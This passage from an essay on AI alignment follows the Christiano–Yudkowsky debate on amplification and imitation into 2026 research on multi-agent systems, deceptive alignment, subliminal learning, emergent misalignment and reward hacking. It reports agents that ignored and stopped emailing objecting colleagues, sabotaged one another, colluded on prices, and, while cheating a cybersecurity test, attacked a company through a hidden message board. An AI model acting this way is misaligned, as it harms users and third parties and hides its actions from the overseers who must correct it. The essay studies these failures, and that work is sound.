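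The same commenter doubted that separate branches of a tree could work well if they needed to learn from each other. Christiano answered that a member could rerun another entire branch as a subquestion. Slow and seemingly wasteful ways of combining the branches' work are acceptable as long as the trained model can learn the results, because the model replaces most of the tree.

That addresses the resources the organization needs, but not who ensures that its design is safe. One participant interpreted Christiano's approach in a way that came close to accepting the complaint. In this interpretation, the members' alignment guarantees only that nobody is trying to sabotage the system, and the rest of the system's safety comes from thinking carefully in advance about how the members should act.

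Moving the problem could still be progress if it made the problem easier. The designers can read the instructions they give to members and test them on small groups, but they can't directly read the goals of a trained network. However, a group that becomes much more capable than its designers may follow those instructions in ways that no small test would reveal. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI thought Christiano's proposals for what to train an AI to do obscured the core difficulty of alignment, while Christiano was not convinced that there was a deep core difficulty.

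The plan could closely resemble Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, as one of Zhu's answers shows. Asked how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket, Zhu proposed that they keep their accumulated knowledge in a shared memory and act as workers in a larger thinking system, like ants in a colony. Zhu was still somewhat confused about how this would work. The FAQ lists as a major open problem whether people can safely split up every task they care about without, in effect, building an aligned AGI out of human transistors.

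## Harmful optimization inside the group, from the 2018 argument to present multi-agent systems

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky depended on keeping harmful optimization out of the group. Harmful optimization is any process that selects for something that can conflict with what the user wants. Such a process can run without any member of the group intending it or knowing about it. Christiano and his readers found several ways it could start, and he proposed defenses against them.

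### Ideas that spread

Members of a large group exchange enormous numbers of messages and reuse whatever seems to work, such as a way of splitting up a task or a rule for judging evidence. The group in effect selects methods for being copied. Suppose each use of one planning method leads on average to 1.1 further uses, and each use of a rival method leads to one. If they start out equally common, the first method is almost 14,000 times as common as its rival after 100 rounds.

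Methods often spread because they are good, but some spread for other reasons. A method for planning bus routes might include an instruction to recommend it to everybody working on a related question, and well-meaning members might follow that instruction because they think they're helping. A more elaborate method might include instructions to find out who is skeptical of it and work around them. Christiano feared that patterns selected this way could eventually become planners themselves, with goals nobody chose and a tendency to resist correction.

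He thought reliability and security amplification could probably solve this if people applied them to whole groups as well as to individuals. For example, three separate groups could work on the same question and vote on the result, so that if a harmful idea took over one group, the other two would outvote it. But he found the problem confusing and thought researchers lacked the tools to analyze it.

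The vote helps only if the groups go wrong independently. Keeping them apart stops an idea from spreading between them, but copies of one model may come up with the same idea separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives harmless examples. When agents in separate runs wrote short fiction on any subject they liked, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of a software project. Distillation can also undo the separation, because the next model learns from what the groups produce.

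### Two innocent questions

A harmful search can also start from two reasonable subquestions. A member asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values, then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" The answer to the second question may be to keep the user from interfering, even though everyone involved means well.

This can happen because the description is bound to be incomplete. Suppose it leaves out how much the user cares about an old neighborhood. The description gives a rail line through the neighborhood 100 points and the best alternative 60. The user will reject the line if they hear about it in time, so the highest-scoring behavior is to build it without telling them.

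In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders suggested that the problem arises when the group knows more about the user while answering the second question than it did for the first. It could then foresee an objection that the description of the user's values had left out. Saunders thought the questions might be safe if the group used the same knowledge for both, or didn't search too hard for the best behavior.

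Christiano replied that the second question could never be made reliably safe and was the wrong one to ask. The member should instead ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values. If the values are only a guess, it is worth consulting the user, because the answer could improve the guess. The group has to keep track of whose values it is trying to describe, as well as the margin of error, or it has no reason to treat the user's objections as evidence.

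Christiano wanted members to take the same care at every step. When they ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast, they should also ask about the pros and cons of that method. If they reason backward from the toast to a step that stops a "meddlesome human" from interfering, they should notice that the step is bad. He thought this looked doable, although the group would need a bigger tree to perform equally well.

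This defense relies on instructions that nobody knew how to write. One commenter had understood the original example differently and guessed that over 80% of readers had been confused too. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what members should do to stay corrigible. He thought good sense would not be enough, because they would also need to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble. He allowed that a paranoid enough person might conceivably manage without a better theory, but he was mainly counting on theoretical progress.

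Dai's argument about small pieces also applies here. A member who receives only a pointer to a set of values can't tell that those values are a guess unless someone says so.

### Searches that fool the judges

If a group replaces insight with a search for the idea its members rate highest, the risk of picking one they wrongly rate highly grows with the size of the search. Suppose one plan in a million is excellent, and one in ten million is harmful but gets an even higher rating. A search through a million plans has about a 10% chance of including a harmful one. A search through a hundred million almost certainly includes one, and the group then picks it over the excellent plans.

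Christiano's main defense was that any search needed to check a candidate should be easier than the search that produced it. A mathematician may try thousands of approaches before finding a proof, but can check each line of the finished proof with hardly any search. An engineer who checks a bridge design has to search for loads that would make the bridge collapse, but this usually takes less searching than designing the bridge did.

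If checking results is always easier than finding them, the group can safely build up to larger searches in stages. It starts with searches so small that a person can safely judge the results, then uses those searches to help judge the results of slightly larger ones, and so on. The judges never have to rely on a search as powerful as the one they are checking.

This could take an infeasible amount of computation. Suppose the group goes through 2⁴⁰ plans, or about a trillion, and checks each one for 2³⁵ possible flaws. Suppose confirming each flaw takes another search, again 32 times smaller, and so on down to 2⁵. The full search would take about 2¹⁸⁰ steps. The group would have to reject most plans after a quick check and use trained models in place of the smaller searches. The defense then depends on distillation having preserved alignment in those models.

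Checking a plan is also sometimes harder than producing one. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but if the primes are large enough, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. A skilled deceiver could use a secret like this to hide a harmful feature in a plan, and the judges might have no practical way to find it. A blind search is unlikely to produce anything so intricate by chance, but that protection is much weaker if the search finds candidates that can plan a deception themselves.

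Some answers take about as much thought to check as to produce. This may be true when the group judges whether a transit plan will still serve a city well in thirty years. Even if checking is easier than producing for nearly every plan, it could still fail on the plan that wins, because among bad plans, a search for the highest rating favors those whose flaws the judges are worst at spotting.

### Predictors with goals of their own

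A group that wants to know how many people will ride a new train line could search a vast range of computer programs for the one that best predicts ridership on existing lines. It might then use that program without understanding how it works. The program could contain a planner with its own goal. The planner would predict accurately so that the group kept using the program, then give a false forecast once an important decision depended on it. Until then, the program's record would look just like an honest program's.

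Christiano thought that learning from data without picking up such a planner was as hard as alignment itself, so he didn't think a plan for alignment could assume a solution. As a defense, he proposed that the group build a model of the world that it could understand. People would supply the reasoning that makes the model accurate, so they would know how that reasoning worked. They wouldn't have to explain everything in the model. For example, it could record that ridership tends to rise after fuel prices do, even if nobody knew why.

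A commenter asked how the model could stay understandable after distillation. Christiano answered that the group would represent the model as a large tree of messages. A neural network would learn to work with a compressed version, which the overseers could unpack to supervise the network. People could then read what is in the model, but they would still have to find out what the network was using it for.

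The group may also be at a disadvantage if it insists on understanding its model. If the best forecasts depend on millions of small regularities that nobody can explain, the group must either predict less well than its rivals or once again accept a mostly opaque model.

### From the group to the training process

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described a closely related danger in training. Training searches for network weights that score well on an objective the developers chose. On some tasks, the network that scores best may be one that runs its own search, toward an objective it acquired during training. The paper called such a network a mesa-optimizer.

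Inner alignment is the problem of matching a trained model's objective to the training objective. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that reflects what people want.

The network's objective and the training objective can lead to the same behavior during training but different behavior afterward. If every maze in training has a green sign at the exit, a network may learn to look for green signs. The most worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a network understands what training rewards and scores well to keep training from changing its objective. This is the same problem as the predictor with a hidden goal, except that training takes the place of the group's search. Hubinger and colleagues argued that deceptive alignment could happen but reported no cases.

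Yudkowsky had often illustrated this danger with the gap between what evolution selected humans for and what people want. Christiano thought the comparison showed that the problem exists but not how hard it is. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he pointed out that nothing in evolution was working to prevent this gap, whereas developers could train a model on situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behavior. They could use a system nearly as smart as the model to guide the training. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed docile superhumans with fairly basic methods, because docility is a simpler target than a particular complex goal.

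The 2019 account made the question about distillation more precise, since distillation is a form of training, but it covers less of what can go wrong inside a group. Hubinger and colleagues applied the term mesa-optimizer to a whole network, not to a smaller agent that emerges inside it. But a thousand networks can exchange messages without further training, and as they do, a catchy idea can spread or two innocent questions can together lead to a harmful result. The group could then contain harmful optimization even if none of its networks had a harmful objective.

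### Agents that defer alone but not together

By 2025, companies were using groups of language models for real work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on the dangers, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals work against each other. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, quotes the report's warning that groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Goals of this kind come closest to what Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about.

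Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. They call an agent corrigible if it would rather wait for a human's approval than act on its own or shut itself off, a narrower definition than Christiano's. In their example, two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. The table gives one system's payoffs.

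| The other system | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from acting |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts off | 5 | 4 |
| Waits | 6 | 4 |
| Acts | 2 | 3 |

A system does better by waiting if it is alone or expects the other to wait, but does better by acting first if it expects the other to act. If each expects the other to act, both act and get 3, although both would have gotten 6 by waiting.

Christiano's helpers all work for one user, so they have no rival to worry about. But another result in the paper is relevant to helpers who pool their evidence. Suppose that an agent's beliefs about the benefit of an action follow a bell curve with mean µ and variance σ², and that β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent prefers to wait only if

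|µ| ≤ σ²/2β

With a mean of 1, a variance of 4 and a β of 1, the limit is 2, so the agent waits. If four agents pool independent evidence and arrive at the same mean, the variance falls to about 1 and the limit to 0.5, so the group would act without asking. It has no harmful goal, but it has become confident enough to trust its own judgment over a fallible person's.

### When the group drops a constraint

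In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single models with groups of the same model on 12 tasks. Ten tasks asked for business advice and drew on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wanted more market share and higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks asked for programs, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The most popular articles tended to be false, and treating fewer patients saved money but missed more cases.

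Shen and colleagues scored each result for business value and ethics. For the business advice, the ethics score measured adherence to the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. Groups of Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than the model did alone. Human raters scored 74 of the business proposals without knowing their source, and gave the groups an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single models. Single models also refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap.

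The transcripts show how the groups came to act unethically. Agents with a broad view of a project raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not. Some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. In one news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation. Having a reviewer may also have made agents less careful about their own work.

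The narrow jobs resemble Christiano's pair of innocent questions, since each job was reasonable but left out something that should have limited it. The treatment of objectors resembles his worry about ideas that spread, because proposals that kept the project moving circulated and objections didn't. But the groups got their goal, profit, from their clients rather than inventing it, and they pursued it less ethically than a single model would have.

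With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on business advice and from 0.15 to less than 0.01 on sepsis treatment, but stayed at 0.14 on news recommendations. Better training of individual models can therefore make groups safer, but Shen and colleagues could not rely on it to do so. Simple forms of review did not close the gap, and the structure of the group made little difference across 90 variations. They found no general gap for the two OpenAI models they tested, though one of them, GPT-4.1, already had low ethics scores when it worked alone. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

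### Failures of coordination and conflict

A group can also do badly without pursuing any unwanted goal. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, and each was only trying to get its own work done. They flooded the system with requests, with some agents sending 30 a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that everyone knew favored the wrong choice, and only one member knew each decisive fact. Across 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups' errors are a failure of ability, but they could matter for safety if the fact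 the group misses is a warning.

Anthropic also set up a conflict by instructing three copies of a model, which did not know about one another, to rewrite the same program in different languages. Each copy quickly concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began sabotaging one another's work. Over 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. The individual agents behaved badly, since nobody had asked for sabotage. However, their instructions were incompatible, whereas members of Christiano's group are supposed to share one purpose.

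### Groups that pursue an unwanted goal

Anthropic's price-setting experiment comes closer to a group with an unwanted goal. Three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they could talk privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. The group steered toward high prices even without a private channel, but each seller's pursuit of its own profit explains this well enough.

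People can also supply the unwanted goal. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. This is a real case of Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. The copies were trained to refuse harmful work, but that did little to prevent this because each copy saw too little of the campaign to recognize its purpose.

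In a more worrying case, which OpenAI researchers described in August 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test themselves chose to attack another company, Hugging Face. The agents set up a hidden message board and shared techniques on it, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were already taking part. According to Anderson, they were trying to get the answers to the test, and probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The goal therefore seems to have come from individual agents, while the group made them more capable and perhaps more willing. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and used models with weakened refusals, so this was not a test of well-behaved models.

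Anderson expects groups like this to become more ambitious. An agent with a large goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. When developers or accidents break up such groups, the most persistent ones survive. This is Christiano's argument about spreading ideas, applied to goals. The attack partly supports Anderson's prediction. The agents set up their message board again after OpenAI cleared it without noticing what it was, but they never moved on to a larger goal. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that developers could easily limit the spread of harmful ideas between current agents.

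Developers can also restrict what a group can do, whatever its goal. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine without internet access and could reach the team's shared database and files only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions.

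Zhang and colleagues conclude that such teams can accomplish ambitious goals within carefully designed safety limits. These limits do not depend on the members' good intentions carrying over to the group, so the team's success is little evidence about whether those intentions carry over. The task was also unusually safe to delegate. The agents had to prove 60 statements, and a program checked each proof line by line, so they could not get a false proof accepted by persuading one another. A team planning a city's transit system would have no such program, so its members would have to judge each other's work.

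## Whether imitating a good person yields a good system, from the 2018 argument to present models

The arguments about groups depend on each member meaning well. In Christiano's plan, the members are models that have learned to imitate a person, so the imitation must preserve that person's good intentions.

Yudkowsky thought imitation was the most interesting idea in the plan. A program that imitates a person exactly has that person's values, but one that learns to win a person's approval may have quite different ones. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky considered Christiano reasonably aligned. He was even fairly comfortable with giving Christiano control of the universe, because he expected to get it back later.

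But Yudkowsky argued that a learner able to imitate a person exactly would have to be so capable that it was already dangerous. A weaker learner could produce a rough imitation, which might lack whatever made the person trustworthy. Nobody could rely on that imitation without knowing how it differed from the person.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky used a Rubik's Cube to explain what exact imitation protects against. Suppose an AI writes a program to solve the puzzle. The developers can check that it solves thousands of scrambled cubes and count the moves. The program would pass all these tests even if it also drove the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out cell-phone signals.

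He called this the X-and-only-X problem. X is a property that people can easily test, such as solving the cube. They want a program designed for X and nothing else, but no simple test covers everything else a program might do.

This gives careless developers an advantage, because they can use the test for X as the reward in reinforcement learning. Careful developers would need a reward for X and only X, which nobody can write down in the same way. Yudkowsky didn't think the problem was unsolvable, but he expected it and similar difficulties to add about two years to a safe project.

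Exact imitation avoids these problems, because an exact copy of someone who would never hide a transmitter in a puzzle program wouldn't hide one either.

Christiano described the cause slightly differently. Training for X selects only for X, but it can produce an agent that also has another goal, Y, and chooses actions that serve both. In this account, the danger is an inner optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues analyzed a year later.

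A commenter suggested that an AI that really tried to do only what its user approves of would avoid the hidden transmitter without anyone having to test for it. The commenter acknowledged that most of the difficulty would then lie in training an AI to have that aim rather than some approximation of it.

### How an imitation can fall short

Yudkowsky asked how quickly the protection weakens as the imitation becomes less exact. He considered three ways an imitation might be close to the original and gave a different answer for each.

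In the best case, the model behaves exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. It might write a slower puzzle program, but it would have no more reason than Christiano to hide a transmitter in it. The protection is nearly as good as with an exact copy, provided that people know for sure that the lower IQ is the only difference.

Another possibility is that the model's output is numerically close to the person's. Yudkowsky expected the protection this gives to disappear very quickly if something chose the differences to do harm. For example, changing 20 characters in a million-character program alters only 0.002% of the text but can be enough to create a back door.

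The worst case is a model that passes the Turing test, meaning people can't tell its behavior from a human's. Passing the test does not rule out harms that people can't detect. For the same reason, Yudkowsky did not think people could make an untrusted superintelligence safe by inspecting its output.

Developers can measure how well a model predicts a person's output, but a model with low prediction error can still differ from the person in a few disastrous ways. They can also ask judges whether the model seems human, but the judges may miss differences.

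Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and that he couldn't rely on it. He wanted imitations that might "mess up all over the place" but would definitely not pursue harmful goals. Amplification would have to make up for the lost competence. In effect, he was aiming for Yudkowsky's best case with a much larger drop in ability, and he needed a way to achieve it without exact imitation.

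One commenter had discussed with Christiano how much imprecision would be tolerable. They imagined people trying their hardest to be helpful assistants to aliens whose culture and minds they barely understood. Christiano thought that some reasonable training could prepare people to help with an enormously important task without causing a catastrophe. The commenter doubted this at first, because avoiding catastrophe might require knowing a huge number of details about the aliens, but later became more optimistic, reasoning that there are not many ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to see coming.

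This is a reasonable argument that good intentions can persist despite a lot of ignorance. But it depends on the helpers actually trying to help, and Yudkowsky doubted that a rough imitation of a person would do that.

### Harder to imitate than to beat

The other half of the dilemma concerns the learner. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a Go program that could beat Shusaku, a famous 19th-century Japanese master, than one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because imitating it requires all of the calculator's abilities on top of the person's own.

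By the same reasoning, an AI that could pass for human under the strictest examination would need every ability a human could display during it, and would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth. An AI that imitated people perfectly, with no subtle additions, would have to be able to represent the equivalent of an entire human brain. Yudkowsky could only see such an AI as a superintelligence.

This creates two problems for the plan. Other developers could build dangerous AI well before anyone could build an AI capable of perfect imitation. And whoever built the imitator would have an unaligned superintelligence before the first round of amplification began. They would need to isolate it so strictly that they couldn't even let it choose which questions to ask people, and would have to train it only on a fixed set of examples.

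Yudkowsky thought that choosing an easier target to imitate didn't help much. Even a model of people with an IQ of 90 thinking for one day would have to stay sensible and well-meaning inside a huge, strange bureaucracy. He thought a learner capable of this could slip "all kinds of shenanigans" past its developers. Later rounds would need still more ability, because each new model has to imitate a whole group.

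He summed up his conditions by letting D stand for the amount of imperfection that the plan allows. A D-imitation is a model of a person with that much imperfection, and a DD-imitation is a similarly imperfect model of a group of D-imitations. Yudkowsky would have taken a practical interest in the plan if he believed that:

- developers could build both kinds of imitation before somebody else's unaligned AI ended the world;
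- both kinds would keep the goodness of the people they imitated;
- groups of them would be capable enough to change the world's situation decisively, in a way that the members' good intentions actually guided;
- developers could either trust the learner that produced the imitations or find the faithful ones among many untrustworthy ones at an acceptable cost.

### A million predictors

Christiano had once suggested a way to meet the last condition. As Yudkowsky understood it, developers would train a million capable predictors of human behavior, varied enough that at least one would have no goal except to predict accurately. They would look for cases where the predictors disagreed, find out what a person actually did, and discard the predictors that were wrong. A predictor with some other goal might predict accurately for years before making a harmful prediction. But it would then disagree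 with the predictor that aimed only for accuracy, and the developers could stop and check.

Yudkowsky objected that running a million predictors instead of one makes the system a million times slower. He also thought catching the dishonest ones could take millions of days of human work.

His estimate starts with a group whose members send a quadrillion messages in all. An attacker could corrupt the result by having a chance to replace any of a billion of those messages, or one in a million. To give its replacements a chance of appearing, a dishonest predictor must take about a millionth of the probability away from what people would really write. Each comparison with real behavior therefore counts against it by only about one part in a million. After a million comparisons, its standing relative to an honest predictor has fallen by a factor of

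(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e

which makes it about 2.7 times less credible than before. Seven million comparisons bring the factor to about 1,100. But with a million predictors in the contest, some dishonest ones will have gained a lead of about 1,000 to 1 through lucky bets. Canceling that lead takes another seven million comparisons, for a total of 14 million.

If each comparison requires somebody to think for a day, 14 million comparisons amount to about 56,000 years of work at 250 days a year. Yudkowsky wasn't sure of the 14 million figure, and suspected that the developers might need that many comparisons for every predictor they wanted to remove. He also didn't see how to do the calculation on a real computer, because it would require each predictor's probabilities for every possible output.

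Christiano's best guess was that a fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor would be enough, however long the output. He didn't explain how, but considered it a tricky math problem of a kind people are good at solving. Comparisons become much more informative if developers can find messages on which predictors disagree strongly. After five more minutes of thought, Yudkowsky added that he might see a way to use fewer samples. His method relied on adversarial networks, in which one network learns to tell another's output from real examples. He thought it would fail for imperfect imitations, where even an honest predictor makes mistakes.

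By then Christiano had given up on the idea for other reasons. He had offered it as one of three possible approaches, not as a necessary part of the plan. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal. Representing many predictors inside one model might have avoided most of the slowdown, but he had become pessimistic about that too, partly because a million predictors wouldn't be enough. If only one in ten million is honest, for example, a random million has less than a 10% chance of including one.

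### Informed oversight and the worst case

In place of exact imitation, Christiano planned to rely on two other methods. They have different jobs.

In informed oversight, an overseer judges an agent's actions and must be able to tell when the agent chose one partly for a harmful purpose. Tests would not reveal the transmitter in the puzzle program. But an overseer that was smarter than the program's author, and could see that the author had been thinking about radio frequencies, would have good reason to reject the program.

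Amplification is meant to supply the smarter overseer. To give that overseer the necessary insight, Christiano suggested training the agent together with a second model that explains the agent's actions and shares some of its weights, so that the explanations could draw on what the agent knows. This doesn't guarantee honest explanations. Although it is easy to check whether an explanation satisfies the overseer, it is hard to check whether it leaves something out, so the X-and-only-X problem recurs.

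Even with a perfect judge of its actions, a model might behave well on ten million training examples and then do something terrible in a situation that none of them covered. Training against worst-case failures is meant to prevent this. Christiano saw three ways to do this: search for situations in which the model is especially likely to do harm, prove that it won't do harm, or understand its internal workings well enough to see why it won't. He had recently become more optimistic about the last two.

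He expected both informed oversight and worst-case training to be hard, and his plan depended on both. If Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed." Shah was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers developed strong tools for looking inside networks, but much less optimistic if the plan also needed formal proofs, which seemed unlikely to work for very large systems. Informed oversight and worst-case training also both need an overseer that is smarter than the agent and still aligned. Whether an overseer can certify its successor became a separate dispute that summer.

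Christiano's answer avoids the dilemma as Yudkowsky stated it, because it doesn't need an exact copy. But it also gives up most of what had attracted Yudkowsky to the plan, since only an exact imitation would remove the need to inspect the model for hidden purposes. Christiano's plan requires that inspection in every round, and in 2018 nobody knew how to do it.

### What language models changed

Christiano returned to the argument after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. He thought progress in language modeling made Yudkowsky's view of imitation look much worse than it had in 2018. Christiano believed inexact imitations of people were on course to do useful work and to agree broadly with people about what one ought to do. He thought it likely, though not clear, that this would remain true when many of them worked together in a bureaucracy. He also found it quite plausible that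 all this would happen well before any model was powerful enough to imitate people merely as a means to some other goal. Once models were that powerful, he expected X-and-only-X to become a giant concern, and he said the issue wasn't settled.

A researcher at MIRI replied that the view didn't look much worse to him yet. He argued that a weak AI passing many tests of good behavior gives little confidence in a later, more dangerous one. He compared this to seeing that our ape-like ancestors had many children and concluding that their descendants would care only about having as many as possible. Another participant pointed out that people say lying is wrong but lie anyway, so a model that imitates people well will learn to do both, and will learn every side of every moral dispute.

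Christiano was right that useful imitation was feasible. Yudkowsky had called it "a pretty huge ask" to imitate people well enough to preserve both their intelligence and their goodness, and he associated that level of imitation with superintelligence. Language models learned to write, reason and give sensible moral advice while still far from superintelligence. Useful imitation was much easier than his comparison with Shusaku suggests, because a model can be useful without being indistinguishable from anybody.

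But fluent imitation doesn't show that the model has kept the values of the people it imitates. Yudkowsky allowed that a weaker AI might produce a rough imitation, but objected that nobody would then know what they had. Sensible advice from a model is evidence that it knows what a good person would say, but doesn't settle whether it acts on this when nobody is checking or when a different answer earns a higher reward. Christiano's guess about bureaucracies also looks less plausible after Shen and colleagues' experiments, in which some groups behaved less ethically than a single copy of the same model.

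Present models are only a partial test of the 2018 claim. They begin by learning to predict text from millions of people, good and bad, whereas Christiano wanted to imitate a small number of carefully chosen people. Developers then train them on examples of good answers, which is closer to his plan, and afterward by reinforcement learning, the method Yudkowsky hoped imitation would replace. It is hard to tell which stage made a finished model behave well or badly, though experiments that change one stage at a time provide better evidence.

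### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment with models that anyone can download.

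The experiment uses two copies of one model. Researchers tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything except properly formatted numbers. They train the second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about owls. They then ask the student to name its favorite animal. A control student trains on numbers from a copy that had no special instruction.

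Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for animals and then tested it with politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored Trump named him in about 78%.

A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists of numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. This supports Yudkowsky's warning about numerical closeness, since two datasets can look nearly identical and still produce students with very different preferences.

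Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred, including those whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, but generally less strongly than numbers did.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is a fragile by-product of one training method, LoRA. LoRA leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Before training, Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues trained all of the weights, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they removed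 the standard opening instructions that the student had seen during training, with the rank 32 figure falling from 50% to 13%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise. They worked with much smaller models and got the effect while training all the weights. They also found that the teacher and student don't have to be copies of the same model, although it helps enormously if they are. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal rose above every control student's, and the median increase among those students, in percentage points.

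| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues found similar transfer when the student wrote its own text and the teacher supplied only probabilities for each next word. Developers increasingly use this form of distillation in the later stages of training.

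Iterated amplification resembles the case in which the effect is strongest, because each new model learns from a group made up largely of copies of its predecessor. If A[n] has a hidden quirk, A[n+1] might inherit it from answers that would look fine to a person who read every word. Good traits can be passed on in the same way, so the effect might also help a good disposition survive distillation. People can't use the answers to find out which traits, good or bad, the new model has inherited.

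### Bad code and bad character

A model can also learn much more from its examples than its trainers intended. In a 2025 experiment, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security holes in response to requests that didn't ask for them. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, they gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed broadly misaligned preferences. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

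In the control experiments, models that learned to write secure code didn't change in this way. Nor did models that learned to write insecure code for requests that gave a harmless educational reason for wanting it. That reason made the insecure code look like help with a lesson rather than sabotage. The models seem to have learned something about what sort of character would write such code, and not just how to write it.

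Later research supports this interpretation. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), several studies found internal features that correspond to a persona and cause the broad misbehavior. Another found that the model learns a general change of persona more easily than a bad habit confined to one subject. Turner and colleagues produced cleaner examples without insecure code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

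This could help or hurt Christiano's plan. If models infer a character from examples, training them on the work of a thoughtful and honest person may teach them to be thoughtful and honest even in situations the examples don't cover. This is roughly what he needed from inexact imitation. But a consistent flaw in one small area of the overseer's work could also change the model's character everywhere. A group whose members see only fragments might well produce work that looks careless or manipulative, even though each member means well.

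The experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect, because they train only on bad examples of a single kind. Some researchers consider this an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless data. However, according to research cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), common remedies can leave the misbehavior in place but hidden until something in a prompt triggers it.

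Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect even when no one supplies bad examples of the final behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained a model on documents that described reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks of the kind a company uses to train its real products. When successful hacks passed 2% of attempts, the model's scores for misaligned behavior began to rise on all six of the researchers' evaluations. A follow-up, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, calls this a plausible model of how misalignment could arise in practice, because documents about reward hacking could easily end up in ordinary training data.

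### A penalty on written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer something close to the insight Christiano wanted. In October 2026 Google described what happened when training accidentally penalized that reasoning.

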